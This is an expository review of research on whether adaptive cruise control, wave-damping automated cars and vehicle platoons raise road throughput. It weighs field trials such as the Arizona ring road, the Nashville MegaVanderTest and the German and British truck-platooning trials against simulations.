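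Makridis and others also measured how quickly an ACC car responded to the car ahead. It took about as long as a human driver and kept a slightly longer time gap. People who forecast higher capacity usually assume quicker reactions, but at least in this test, the car as a whole didn't react more quickly than a human driver, however fast its processor was.

ACC can be stable. Zheng and colleagues ran their own control software on six automated cars, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and spread the cars evenly through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles behind a leader at constant speed. Humans drove the rest. In the line of 7, speed oscillations grew only slightly. The automated cars still reduced the oscillations considerably in the line of 10, but made no significant difference in the lines of 13 and 20. Six cars in 20 is 30%, the same share that cleared the jam in Kesting and colleagues' simulation.

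The test also showed that as the share of automated cars fell, the vehicles drove closer together and the flow rose. The automated cars had calmed the traffic partly by leaving more room, which let fewer vehicles through. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and flow for their particular settings. They also mention tests by Shi and Li that found much the same with commercial cars. Longer gaps made traffic steadier and reduced fuel use, but could push capacity below that of human traffic.

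### Simulations fitted to recorded driving

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, used recordings to model how automated cars behave, whereas most simulations have to assume it. They collected short stretches in which one vehicle followed another and sorted them into four groups by whether the leader and the follower were automated or human-driven. For each stretch, they fitted the six parameters of a standard car-following model that Kesting and colleagues had also used. They then trained a second model to produce realistic parameters for a given speed and spacing, and used these to simulate whole streams of traffic.

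At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers, but at 20 and 30 metres per second (72 and 108 km/h) they kept shorter ones. More automated cars therefore reduced flow in slow traffic and increased it in fast traffic.

The longer headways that automated cars keep at low speed matter because congested traffic is slow. Lyu and colleagues simulated traffic on a ring at every density. In the simulations that used behaviour from the two higher speeds, traffic with many automated cars reached higher peak flows. At densities beyond the peak, speeds dropped, the cars kept their longer low-speed headways, and traffic made up entirely of automated cars had the lowest flow of all the mixtures shown. These results suggest that today's automated cars increase a road's capacity when traffic is moving well and reduce it when the road is already jammed.

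The simulations also produced waves. In lines of 100 vehicles at 36 km/h, the largest disturbances grew by a factor of about 3.5 from the first vehicle to the last when many automated cars drove in groups. That is only about 1.3% per car over 99 followers. The corresponding factor was 1.4 at 72 km/h and below 1.05 at 108 km/h. Human drivers also amplified disturbances at low speed, but at the higher speeds automated followers were more likely than human drivers to amplify them.

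Grouping automated cars makes this worse because their gains multiply. A human driver between two of them can interrupt the growth, whereas ten similar cars in a row each amplify the wave a little more. Lyu and colleagues therefore warn that a lane reserved for automated cars can raise capacity only if those cars are string stable at the speeds they drive there.

The headway result is less certain at higher speeds than in slow traffic. Much of the high-speed data for automated cars came from motorways, so the short headways may partly reflect the road rather than the vehicle. The simulation also used a single-lane road with no ramps or bottlenecks, and each car kept the same parameters while the traffic around it changed. The low-speed finding fits tests of commercial cars better. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Shang and Stern, among others, that found cautious gaps, late responses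 or string instability in cars on sale. They observe that studies reporting large gains often assume cars that communicate or have controllers designed for stability.

### One controlled car on a ring road

Some researchers have built such controllers and tried them in real traffic. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) repeated the circular-track experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. One car could control its own speed, though a person always steered it. The other drivers were asked to imagine rush-hour traffic and close any gap in front of them, so that nobody would smooth the wave on purpose. In each of three runs, the researchers waited for a wave to form before changing how the one car drove.

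In the first run, the car used a controller called FollowerStopper, which held a target speed set by an observer and slowed down only when the gap to the car ahead became unsafe. It began to slow at a gap of 6 metres if both cars were moving at the same speed, or 15 metres if it was closing at 3 metres per second. Otherwise it drove at roughly the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap grow when the car ahead sped away and shrink when that car braked.

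In the second run, a trained driver received a target speed and tried to hold it without automation. In the third run, a different controller calculated the target by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. When the gap ahead became long, the controller drove the car up to 1 metre per second faster than that average.

| Control of the one car | Flow with the wave (vehicles/h) | Flow in the best controlled period | Change in flow | Change in fuel use |
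|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 1,827 | 2,085 | +14.1% | −42.5% |
| Trained human driver | 1,828 | 2,008 | +9.8% | −22.1% |
| Self-set average speed | 1,755 | 1,711 | −2.5% | −28.1% |

One car in about twenty convincingly damped the wave, without a radio link or instructions to the other drivers. Hard braking in the first run fell from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12, and fuel use fell substantially in all three runs.

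The evidence for a gain in throughput is much weaker. The 14.1% compares the best 55 seconds of control with the 47 seconds just after the wave appeared. When the researchers later returned to the same target speed, the flow was 1,938 vehicles an hour, only 6% above the starting value. After they switched the controller off and the wave came back, the flow rose to 2,133, the highest of the run. The drivers may have gone faster as they got used to the track. With only one run of each kind, and a slight loss in the third, the experiment doesn't establish whether such a car adds throughput, or how much.

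A ring also leaves out much of what limits traffic on a motorway. The number of cars is fixed, nobody can cut into a gap, and no ramp or narrowing holds up the flow. The track held about 81 cars per kilometre. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that ring-road experiments produced about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on real motorways. A controller on the ring therefore had more waves to remove than it would on a motorway.

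In the first run, the controlled car matched the speed of the traffic at a target of 7.5 metres per second, and the wave nearly vanished. When the researchers raised the target to 8, slightly faster than the cars ahead could go, the car kept catching up and having to brake. The wave returned, and the flow fell from 2,085 to 1,952 vehicles an hour.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The same line of research led to a much larger trial on a public road, called the MegaVanderTest. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities working with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department, drove 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. 276 pole-mounted cameras recorded the surrounding traffic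 along 4.2 miles (6.8 kilometres) of the road.

Even getting the cars onto the motorway was a capacity problem. Ameli and colleagues describe a first plan in which all 100 cars would drive the same loop, turning round at an exit and coming back. This would have added about 176 cars an hour to a traffic light where 355 already turned left at rush hour. The team feared that the queue would disrupt traffic, so they divided the cars between two overlapping loops with different exits.

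*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the control system's two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A second program, in the car, adjusted the factory ACC to follow the target while keeping a safe distance. The central program could detect slow traffic well beyond the range of a car's own sensors. The team tried several designs for the program in the car. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

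The controlled cars were a small part of the traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) gives an expected share of 1% to 3%, or one automated car for every 30 to 100 human drivers, while Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* gives about 5%. The 2023 paper's controller ran on only one of the 100 cars. The published version reports that this car reduced speed oscillations and speed differences between vehicles in rush-hour traffic.

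The clearest figure for the wider benefit is the fuel saving. In their survey of earlier work, Ji and colleagues list a 12% to 16% cut in carbon dioxide, and therefore in fuel use, for the reinforcement-learning controllers in field data, and a 35% cut for the same type of controller in simulation. The field saving was less than half the simulated one, but still large for so few controlled cars.

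Ji and colleagues' calculation suggests the field figure is plausible. They took nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same stretch of Interstate 24 and computed how each journey would have looked with the waves smoothed out. They kept every travel time the same and let a car fall at most a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind its original path. Without making any journey faster, smoothing cut the carbon dioxide from passenger cars by 10% to 14%, depending on the lane, and trucks saved about twice as much.

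Ameli and colleagues name energy use, variation in speed and the frequency of braking as the main measurements of the MegaVanderTest. Throughput, in vehicles per hour, isn't among them, although the cameras could presumably have supplied it. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* does, however, list higher flow at bottlenecks as the central program's second objective. It reports that density fell by 8% overall, by 10% downstream of the bottleneck and by 52% while congestion was forming.

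These figures don't show how the flow changed. Flow is density times speed, so a 10% fall in density raises flow only if speed rises by more than 11%. The large fall while congestion was forming suggests that the queue built up later or less densely, as in Kesting and colleagues' simulation, but fewer cars arriving could produce the same fall. To claim a gain in throughput, the project would need vehicle counts at the bottleneck with and without the controlled cars, on comparable days. Its published accounts of the test instead report benefits in fuel use and smoothness.

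### Kerner's objection

The German physicist Boris Kerner argues that most of this research rests on a mistaken idea of capacity. He stresses that the same flow can pass a bottleneck one day and collapse the next. In his view, a road has a range of capacities at any moment, not one. When flow is within that range, free traffic survives small disturbances but collapses when a large enough one reaches a bottleneck.

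The evidence comes from detectors on the A5 motorway in Germany. On 22 March 2001, a jam that had formed further down the road travelled back through an on-ramp where traffic had been flowing freely. The jam continued upstream, but traffic at the ramp stayed slow. The flow there could be as high as just before the jam arrived, so the ramp could pass vehicles at the same rate whether traffic was free-flowing or slow, and the passing jam had switched it from the first state to the second.

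Researchers who hold the standard view accept that breakdown is partly random. According to Kerner's 2016 review, they attribute the randomness to changes in the weather, the share of trucks and the mix of timid and aggressive drivers. On this view, capacity varies from hour to hour but has only one value at a time. Many of them would also call the event on the A5 a spillover, meaning congestion that arrived from elsewhere. Kerner replies that a spillover can explain slow traffic while the jam is at the ramp, but not after it has left.

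Kerner seems right that an average capacity hides something important, but it is less clear that this discredits the other models. In Kesting and colleagues' simulations, the flow at which traffic broke down also varied from run to run, and a lane carried less traffic after it had jammed. A standard model can therefore produce some of the behaviour Kerner describes. He still rejects the conclusions of nearly all earlier simulations of mixed traffic, including Kesting and colleagues', because he thinks their simulated human drivers don't reproduce how real breakdowns start.

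In Kerner's simulations, about 5% of automated cars can be enough to make a breakdown more likely, even when any line made up of those cars would be string stable. The ACC rule may be the reason. When a car merges from a ramp into the gap ahead of an ACC car, the distance is suddenly too short, and the ACC car brakes until the full time gap is back. According to Kerner, real drivers accept a range of distances and mainly match the speed of the car ahead, rather than aiming for one fixed time gap. In his simulations, an ACC that imitates this disturbs traffic less at a ramp, and either reduces the probability of breakdown or leaves it unchanged.

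These results depend on Kerner's model of human drivers, just as the optimistic results depend on other models, and he is testing a controller of his own design. The 2016 review also found that some settings of ordinary ACC make breakdowns less likely. Still, a test that measures only steady flow or only string stability could miss the disturbance that one car causes at a busy ramp.

### The objective of each controller

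Ordinary ACC and the wave-damping cars use similar sensors, engines and brakes. In Nashville, the researchers even controlled the cars through their factory ACC. The two systems differ mainly in what their designers wanted them to achieve. The ACC rule accounts for the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, but not for the traffic behind. A car that restores its gap promptly does well by this rule even if the twentieth car behind it has to stop. FollowerStopper lets the gap vary so that the car can hold a steadier speed for the cars behind it to follow.

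Later designs are explicitly meant to benefit other vehicles too. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes connected cars that also measure what the vehicles behind them are doing and adjust their speed accordingly. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller whose objective includes what the paper calls altruism, a reward for damping the wave. The MegaVanderTest's designers likewise aimed to reduce the fuel use of all vehicles in the traffic, not only their own.

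Computing speed contributed little to the benefit on the ring road. The trained driver in the second run had ordinary human reactions and no automation, but he damped the wave and cut fuel use by 22% by holding 16 miles an hour (26 km/h), as instructed, instead of closing gaps. A faster computer with the usual ACC objective would mostly close gaps sooner. It could still improve stability by responding with less delay, provided the carmaker didn't use the faster response to set a shorter following distance.

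Cars that damp waves face a practical problem that did not appear on the ring road. Ji and colleagues note that a car may have to open a gap of up to 320 metres to absorb a large wave, and in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into such gaps or tailgated the car leaving them. Driving at the average speed saves the owner fuel and adds almost no travel time, but much of the saving goes to drivers further back, who didn't pay for the system. Carmakers sell ACC for comfort and safety, and have little commercial reason to tune it to benefit those drivers.

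Road authorities could ask for some of this without asking for enormous gaps. Lyu and colleagues argue that capacity depends on the gap a car keeps, while amplification depends on how it responds when the car ahead changes speed, so engineers can improve the response without lengthening the gap. The disturbances that grew in their simulations were slow, lasting a minute or more at 36 km/h and far longer at motorway speeds. A short test with two or three cars could easily miss them, and Lyu and colleagues recommend adding slow, repeated speed changes to string-stability tests for automated cars.

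## Platoons of trucks and cars on public roads

Platooning depends on short gaps, which are the hardest for ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) to keep stable, so platoons usually rely on the radio link of cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). Most road trials have used trucks, which burn a lot of fuel overcoming air resistance.

### What truck platooning promised

Air drag can account for up to a quarter of a heavy truck's fuel use, according to Wang and Lim. A truck close behind another uses less fuel because it drives in the slipstream, and the lead truck also saves a little.

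Platooning was also supposed to free up road space. PATH, the Californian research programme, expected platoons of three to double the number of trucks a lane could carry, to about 1,500 an hour. Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019), the report on a German trial, calculates that two trucks in a platoon occupy about 50 metres of road instead of 90, and three occupy 80 instead of 155.

These lengths exclude the space in front of the first truck. If trucks are 18 metres long and keep the German legal distance of 50 metres, each needs 68 metres of road. Two trucks 15 metres apart, with 50 metres clear in front of them, need 101 metres, or about 50 each. A lane full of such pairs would carry 35% more trucks, whereas comparing 90 metres with 50 gives 80%. Even the 35% gain depends on drivers now keeping the legal distance, and the German report notes that many leave much less.

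The remaining hoped-for benefit was fewer driver hours, for instance if time spent in a following truck could count as rest. Supporters often argue that platooning needs this saving to pay for itself. One driver interviewed before the German trial expected that two trucks would need only one driver and that the other driver would end up at the job centre. But every truck in the German and British trials still had a driver.

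### How a platoon forms and breaks up

National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes how three DAF trucks formed and broke up platoons in a British trial. The leader drove normally or with adaptive cruise control, and the drivers agreed over headsets when to form a platoon. The second and third trucks then drove up to 2 km/h above their cruising speed until the gaps had shrunk from about 38 metres to 19. From then on, software controlled their acceleration and braking while the drivers steered. To break up the platoon, the second truck slowed by 5 km/h and the third by 8 km/h until the gaps were wide again. If a car moved in between two trucks, the system detected it and made more room.

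The platoon forms slowly because the trucks' speeds differ so little. With a difference of 2 km/h, the second truck needs 34 seconds to gain 19 metres. The third has to make up both gaps, which takes more than a minute.

Linked trucks respond very quickly. A driver in the German trial said that the truck behind was braking before he could have lifted his foot from the accelerator. But the distance a truck needs to stop also depends on its load and its brakes, which a quicker response doesn't change. The British team had planned a time gap of 0.5 seconds, or 12 metres, but had to use 0.8 seconds, or 19 metres, because braking performance varied too much in real conditions.

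### Fuel savings on test tracks

PATH ran two trucks 3 metres apart and three trucks 4 metres apart. The leader used about 5% less fuel and the followers 10% to 15% less, which Wang and Lim call conservative estimates. Japan's Energy ITS project measured savings of about 15% with four trucks 4 metres apart. In the European SARTRE project, which ran two trucks 5 metres apart, the leader saved up to 7% and the follower up to 16%. TNO (2021), a Dutch research organisation, cites a review of such studies in which the average saving for a whole platoon reached 16%.

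If drag accounts for a quarter of fuel use, a 15% saving means the slipstream removes 60% of the drag. Some tests found smaller savings. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) reports net savings of 5.2% to 7.8% for a three-truck platoon in a joint Canadian and American study. Bichiou, Rakha and Abdelghaffar (2020), in *A Simple Cooperative Platooning Controller for Connected Vehicles*, cite a track test in which the best saving was 6.4%, at a gap of 9 metres. They also describe an airflow simulation in which trucks following at 5 metres got so little cooling air that their engine fans ran continuously, which used up some of the fuel saved.

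At 85 km/h, a vehicle covers a 4-metre gap in 0.17 seconds. The German and British road trials used gaps about four or five times as long.

### The German trial

In the European Truck Platooning Challenge of 2016, several manufacturers drove platoons long distances on public motorways in light traffic. A board member of the truck maker MAN, quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, regarded the event as proof that the technology works. MAN then tried platooning in daily freight operations with DB Schenker, Deutsche Bahn's logistics company, in a project called EDDI.

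Two MAN trucks travelled between Munich and Nuremberg in 2018, usually about 15 metres apart and at no more than 80 km/h. They covered 35,000 kilometres. On freight runs, they left Munich at 21:30 and started back at 01:30, when roads are fairly empty. Ten professional drivers took part.

The route between the two depots was 145 kilometres long, and about 105 kilometres of it were suitable for platooning. The trucks drove an average of 73 kilometres, half the route, in a platoon. Their permit required them to separate at motorway interchanges, before roadworks, on slopes steeper than 4% and in dense traffic. Each trip had four planned separations and two more caused by radio problems. Other vehicles cutting in caused less than one separation per trip on average. Wet roads ruled out platooning about a quarter of the time.

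The following truck used 3% to 4% less fuel than an identical truck outside a platoon, and the leader used about 1.3% less. Each separation used about 0.1 litres of extra fuel. For a truck that burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres, six separations would use about 1.4% of the fuel for the trip. The comparison was also slightly biased against the platoon, because the truck outside it had GPS-based cruise control that saves fuel by coasting, and the platoon couldn't coast at its fixed speed.

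### The British trial

HelmUK tested platooning under harder conditions, with three trucks that drove more than 12,000 miles (19,000 kilometres) on the M5 and M6 motorways over 58 days. On some days they platooned with gaps of 0.8 seconds, and on others they followed one another using ordinary adaptive cruise control, typically at 1.6 seconds. The safety plan let them stay together at only about one junction in ten, because drivers joining the motorway might not find room between them.

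On platooning days, the trucks spent 36.8% of their driving time in a platoon and another 5.7% closing up. On the M5, where platooning was easier, the three trucks together used 0.5% less fuel than with adaptive cruise control. The leader saved nothing, and the followers saved 0.8% and 1.1%. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The raw saving on the M6 was much higher, at 4.2%, but the trucks platooned there for only 13.6% of the time. All three trucks saved similar amounts, although a slipstream should help the leader least. National Highways attributed the result mainly to differences in driving speed, probably caused by heavier traffic on the days without platooning, and considered the M5 figure more reliable. Reporting only the overall average of 1.6% would have attributed savings from lighter traffic to platooning.

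Junctions on the route were 5.6 kilometres apart on average, almost exactly the English norm. At 85 km/h, a truck covers that distance in four minutes and has to close and reopen its gap on the way. A typical spell of platooning lasted two to three minutes, and most spells were shorter than two. The trucks needed 100 to 120 seconds in formation to recover the fuel used to close up, so many spells saved barely any fuel overall.

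Using only data from steady driving, the team estimated that an unbroken platoon would save the leader 1.6% and the followers about 6% compared with ACC. Wider gaps and a comparison with trucks that were already following each other therefore seem to explain most of the drop from PATH's 10% to 15% to about 6%, and interruptions seem to explain most of the further drop to the 1% measured on the M5. Trucks following each other with ordinary ACC already save 2.9% compared with trucks driving alone, which also helps to explain why the German result looks better.

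### Finding partners and buyers

A truck equipped for platooning still needs another equipped truck going the same way at the same time. DB Schenker found that about a quarter of its routes had at least two departures a day to the same depot. Those routes make up nearly 40% of the kilometres its trucks drive, a promising share for a large company with regular overnight services.

British hauliers were less enthusiastic. They worried about the cost of rescheduling trips, and operators with large fleets wanted a fuel saving of at least 2% before they would invest. Competing companies would also have to agree on who drives in front, since the leader gains so little. National Highways considered a system of payments between operators and concluded it would be too complicated for the sums involved.

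Daimler gave up on platooning in 2019 while still expecting trucks to become autonomous, according to a headline in Motor Transport, a British trade magazine. Others continued, including the European ENSEMBLE project, which worked on common standards for platooning trucks of different makes and showed that the radio-linked controls work across manufacturers. Ladino, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Cross-Platform Simulation Architecture with application to truck platooning impact assessment* (2021) that mixed platoons are harder to keep stable because the trucks brake differently and each maker keeps its software secret. ENSEMBLE (2022) relied on a simulator to estimate the effect of platoons on traffic.

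After HelmUK, National Highways recommended introducing the radio-linked braking for its safety benefits, but with gaps no shorter than those of ordinary adaptive cruise control. That would be easier to approve, but would give up nearly all of the road space that platooning was meant to save.

### Seven cars across the Netherlands

Platoons of cars have had similar problems. *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Knoop, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a June 2018 trip in which seven cars drove 465 kilometres from Groningen to Rotterdam by way of Amsterdam and Eindhoven. The cars were ordinary BMWs, Mercedes, an Audi and a Tesla, with adaptive cruise control and automatic lane centring but no radio link between them. Their drivers were trained and had used the cars for months.

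The platoon had a lot of help. The authorities let it stay in the left lane, away from traffic using the ramps, and drive about 10 km/h over the speed limit to avoid holding up others. Traffic reports and the navigation app Waze announced its location. The drivers chose the shortest following distance.

Other drivers cut in anyway, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that even the shortest ACC setting leaves a fairly large gap. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) attributes the cut-ins to aggressive lane changes. Knoop and colleagues concluded that deliberately keeping a platoon together is difficult in busy traffic. They also found that speed changes grew so much from car to car that such systems suit platoons of no more than three or four cars. A radio link might prevent this growth, but it wouldn't stop other drivers from cutting in.

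### What platoons do to the traffic around them

The truck trials mostly measured fuel use, and one platoon of two or three trucks can reveal little about the capacity of a motorway. HelmUK checked the traffic at junctions where its platoon stayed together and found no visible effect on speed or flow. Researchers have used simulations to study the effect of many platoons.

Calvert, Schakel and van Arem (2019), in *Evaluation and modelling of the traffic flow effects of truck platooning*, simulated part of a European motorway corridor, varying the amount of traffic, gap settings, platoon sizes and share of equipped trucks. Platooning slightly worsened the flow when the road had spare capacity, and worsened it much more when the road was saturated, which is when extra road space would be most useful. They recommended allowing platoons only outside busy periods, although they suspected that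 truck drivers would avoid platooning in heavy traffic even without a restriction.

Platoons can obstruct cars joining or leaving a motorway. Three trucks with 50 metres between them leave two gaps that a joining car can use, but a platoon of three forms a barrier 80 metres long. If the platoon is doing 80 km/h and a car on the slip road, level with the back of the last truck, is doing 90, the car needs 29 seconds and 720 metres of road to get past. That is longer than most merging lanes. The driver can instead brake and join slowly behind the platoon, or squeeze in between two trucks. Drivers in the outer lanes who want to leave at the next exit face the same choice.

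When a car cuts into a platoon, the truck behind it may have to brake because the gap is too short. The car has no radio link to the platoon, so the truck switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a longer gap. In dense traffic, the braking can grow into a stop-and-go wave. Calvert and colleagues cite research by Yang and others in which drivers were willing to cut through gaps of 17.5 metres at about 100 km/h.

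Closing the gap between trucks further would discourage some cars from cutting in. In the German trial, fewer vehicles cut in at 15 metres than at 21, and one truck driver said he would go down to 12. But the cars still have to get on and off the motorway. In the simulations, the gap setting made no significant difference to how long merging took.

Breaking up the platoon before each ramp solves the merging problem. A 2004 study by Tabibi, which Calvert and colleagues cite, found that this could raise capacity near the ramp by as much as 7% to 15%. But the British trucks lost most of their fuel saving by breaking up, so the trucks' operator and the other drivers want opposite things at a busy junction. National Highways considered traffic signals that would hold cars on the slip road until the platoon had passed, but these would lengthen the queue there and could push it back onto local roads.

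Ramezani and others, by contrast, modelled a heavily congested American motorway and found that trucks with CACC improved both speed and flow. Tsugawa and others calculated that platoons of two or three trucks could raise capacity by up to 25%, and platoons of ten could more than double it, but only in a lane reserved for them. Calvert and colleagues think gains of that size are impossible in mixed traffic, because too few trucks are equipped and too many other vehicles get in the way. Their own result comes from one corridor and one model of how drivers merge, so the size of the loss is uncertain, though their explanation for it is more convincing.

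Car platoons can help a whole road network much less than they help the lanes they use. Bichiou and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic in central Los Angeles, about 144,000 trips, with car platoons in the two left-hand lanes of the motorways. Platooning cut the headway between cars by 45%, which alone would let a lane carry about 80% more cars. Yet average travel time fell by no more than 5%, and there was no clear benefit until about 30% of cars could platoon. Because the number of trips was fixed, the simulation measured delay, not the roads' capacity.

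### Slowing platoons down to clear a queue

Platoons might do more for throughput if somebody controlled when they reached a bottleneck. Čičić, Jin and Johansson (2019), in *Coordinating Vehicle Platoons for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion and Throughput Improvement*, propose using them to hold other traffic back. In their scheme, a central computer monitors the bottleneck and sets how fast approaching truck platoons drive and whether they occupy one lane or two.

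The method exploits the capacity drop, the loss of flow once a queue has formed. Suppose three lanes narrow to two, which can carry 4,400 vehicles an hour, or 3,960 with a queue. If 4,200 arrive each hour, the two lanes can carry them all until something causes a queue. The queue then grows by 240 vehicles an hour, even though the lanes could carry the same traffic if it cleared.

If a platoon 10 kilometres upstream of the bottleneck slows to 50 km/h and spreads across two of the three lanes, while other traffic does 100 km/h, only one lane of vehicles, 2,200 an hour, can get past. The thinner traffic reaches the bottleneck after 6 minutes and the platoon after 12. In between, 220 vehicles arrive and 396 leave, so the queue shrinks by 176. The platoon has to move back into one lane early enough to release the traffic behind it gradually, so a long queue may need several platoons. Once the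 queue has gone, the bottleneck can pass all 4,200 vehicles an hour, 6% more than before.

In simulations by Čičić and colleagues, this control cut the median delay by 75.6%. Even the trucks lost less time with it, because they no longer had to queue. As with the jam-avoiding cars described earlier, a small gain in flow can greatly reduce delay, and here the gain comes from slowing some vehicles down.

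The proposal needs an operator with accurate traffic data, enough platoons at the right moments, and truck drivers willing to block two lanes. The simulation treats traffic as a fluid, so it doesn't model impatient drivers trying to squeeze past. The trucks would also lose some of their slipstream. Bichiou and colleagues cite an airflow study in which two trucks driving side by side burned 11% more fuel.

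### Predicted and measured gains

The table's fuel predictions come from PATH's test track. HelmUK's fuel figures are for the M5 and compare platooning with ordinary ACC.

| Gain | Predicted | Measured on public roads | Reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, leading truck | About 5% | 1.3% in EDDI, none in HelmUK | Safety gaps of 15 to 19 metres instead of 3 to 4 |
| Fuel, following trucks | 10% to 15% | 3% to 4% in EDDI, about 1% in HelmUK | Safety gaps, and fuel spent on re-forming after junctions |
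| Share of the trip in a platoon | All of it, on a test track | Half the distance in EDDI, 37% of driving time in HelmUK | Junctions, roadworks, hills, dense traffic, cut-ins |
| Trips with a partner | Any truck with the equipment | No count; DB Schenker estimates 40% of its kilometres | Few trucks leave for the same place at the same time |
| Driver hours | Fewer | No saving | Every truck still had a driver |
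| Trucks per lane | Up to 25% more with two or three per platoon, in a reserved lane | No visible effect from one platoon; simulations of mixed traffic range from a loss to a gain | Blocked ramps, cut-ins, too few equipped trucks |

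## City streets: faster starts at traffic lights and longer queues

Truck platoons on motorways lost most of their benefit because they had to break up at junctions. In a city, a junction may be the best place to form a platoon, because a red light already gathers the cars and they are all due to leave when it turns green. City streets also account for almost two thirds of congestion in large American cities, according to an estimate cited in *Modeling and Measuring Impact of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Askari, Farias and colleagues, 2016).

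### How many cars a traffic light lets through

Once a light turns green and the first few cars are moving, the queue leaves at a fairly steady rate. The capacity of a lane at the junction is this discharge rate multiplied by the share of time that the light is green:

lane capacity at a junction = (3,600 / headway) × green share

With a headway of 2 seconds, a lane would discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour if the light stayed green. If the light is green 45% of the time, the lane's capacity is 810 vehicles an hour. Cutting the headway to 0.8 seconds raises the discharge rate to 4,500 and multiplies the capacity by two and a half, to 2,025, with the same road and signal timing.

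Junctions usually limit the flow of city streets. *Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (Lioris, Pedarsani and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a junction where four streets meet. Each street has one lane for through traffic and one for left turns. Each of the eight lanes can carry 1,900 vehicles an hour, or 15,200 in total, but only two of the eight streams can safely cross at once, so the junction passes 3,800. Packing cars more tightly between junctions would not increase this flow, because the streets can already carry four times as much as the junction.

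Human drivers use green lights inefficiently. Lioris and colleagues examined road-sensor records for one lane at a junction in Santa Clarita, California, during a single 50-second green. The first driver took about 3.5 seconds to enter the junction, and the first five cars took 14.2 seconds, or 2.83 seconds per car. That rate equals 1,272 vehicles per hour of green, while the Highway Capacity Manual recommends a base rate of 1,900. One green phase at one junction is a tiny sample, but other estimates go as low as 1,200, so there seems to be much room for improvement.

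### The prediction of doubled throughput

Lioris and colleagues calculate that the lane would discharge 4,800 vehicles an hour, 2.5 times the manual's rate, if all the cars in the queue crossed as a platoon at 45 miles an hour (72 km/h) with headways of 0.75 seconds. Drivers would only have to switch on adaptive cruise control (ACC) while waiting at the light, and a radio link would let the cars start together instead of one after another.

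A higher discharge rate at one light sends cars to the next one sooner, so the researchers also studied networks of lights, using three queue models. The simplest predicted both more throughput and less delay, which the researchers dismissed as unrealistic because the model had no red phases. In the other two, if every light discharges cars three times as fast and three times as many cars arrive, throughput triples, but each driver waits as long as before and the queues become three times as long.

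A simulation of 16 junctions near Los Angeles produced a similar result. When the researchers raised demand from 14,350 to about 43,300 vehicles an hour under ordinary fixed signal timing, the average total number of queued cars rose from 197 to 586, while the average delay at the junction they studied most closely fell slightly, from 9.9 to 8.6 seconds.

However, this simulation used what traffic engineers call point queues, which take up no road and so never reach the junction behind, no matter how many cars join them. Lioris and colleagues were aware of the problem and worked through an example with a street that holds 20 cars. Say the light is red for one minute and green for the next, 10 cars arrive each minute, and 30 a minute can leave on green. The queue never exceeds 10 cars. If arrivals and discharge both triple, 30 cars arrive during the red minute but only 20 fit, so 50 of the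 60 cars that arrive in each two-minute cycle get through. Throughput is 2.5 times what it was, instead of three times, because the bottleneck is now the length of the street rather than the light.

Changing the lights more often would shorten the queues, and Lioris and colleagues recommend giving up part of the gain in throughput to do this. Each change loses a few seconds while the junction clears. If a cycle includes 10 such seconds, a 90-second cycle leaves 89% of the time for traffic and a 30-second cycle leaves 67%. Switching from the longer cycle to the shorter one would therefore reduce a threefold gain to about 2.25-fold. Well-timed lights could also let a platoon pass several junctions without stopping, so it would need no space to queue.

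The prediction also holds only if every car has the technology. In a queue of twelve cars, two human drivers in second and fifth place cut the gain from a factor of 2.7 to 1.7. Each human driver leaves a long headway, and so does the car behind, because it has to start a new platoon.

### Three cars on a test track

*Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning* (Smith, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drove three cars on a closed track in the Californian desert. Each car broadcast a forecast of its speed for the next two seconds. The followers used the forecasts to stay 6 metres behind the car in front, even while accelerating, and held that distance to within about a metre.

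The track had no traffic light, so the researchers treated a run in which the cars sped up and slowed down as a start from a stop line, and calculated the flow from the time between the first car and the third. The flow was 4,463 vehicles an hour, or a headway of 0.81 seconds, very close to what Lioris and colleagues had assumed. When the followers ignored the forecasts, the flow was 2,731 vehicles an hour.

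Both figures are for computer-driven cars. In the slower run, the cars kept enough distance to stop safely if the car ahead suddenly braked as hard as it could. In the faster run, they kept only enough distance to stop safely if the car ahead did what it had announced. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some risk, but consider the risk necessary for a worthwhile gain. The cars had the same computers in both runs, so the extra 63% came from accepting a smaller safety margin because the cars had better information.

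Two headways are also weak evidence for a queue of twenty cars, in which small errors have more chances to grow. The platoon also needs a clear road. In the team's simulation, flow at the first junction was 4,336 vehicles an hour with forecasts and 2,150 without. At a later junction, a slower ordinary car in front cut the gain by about two thirds, with flows of 2,478 and 1,711.

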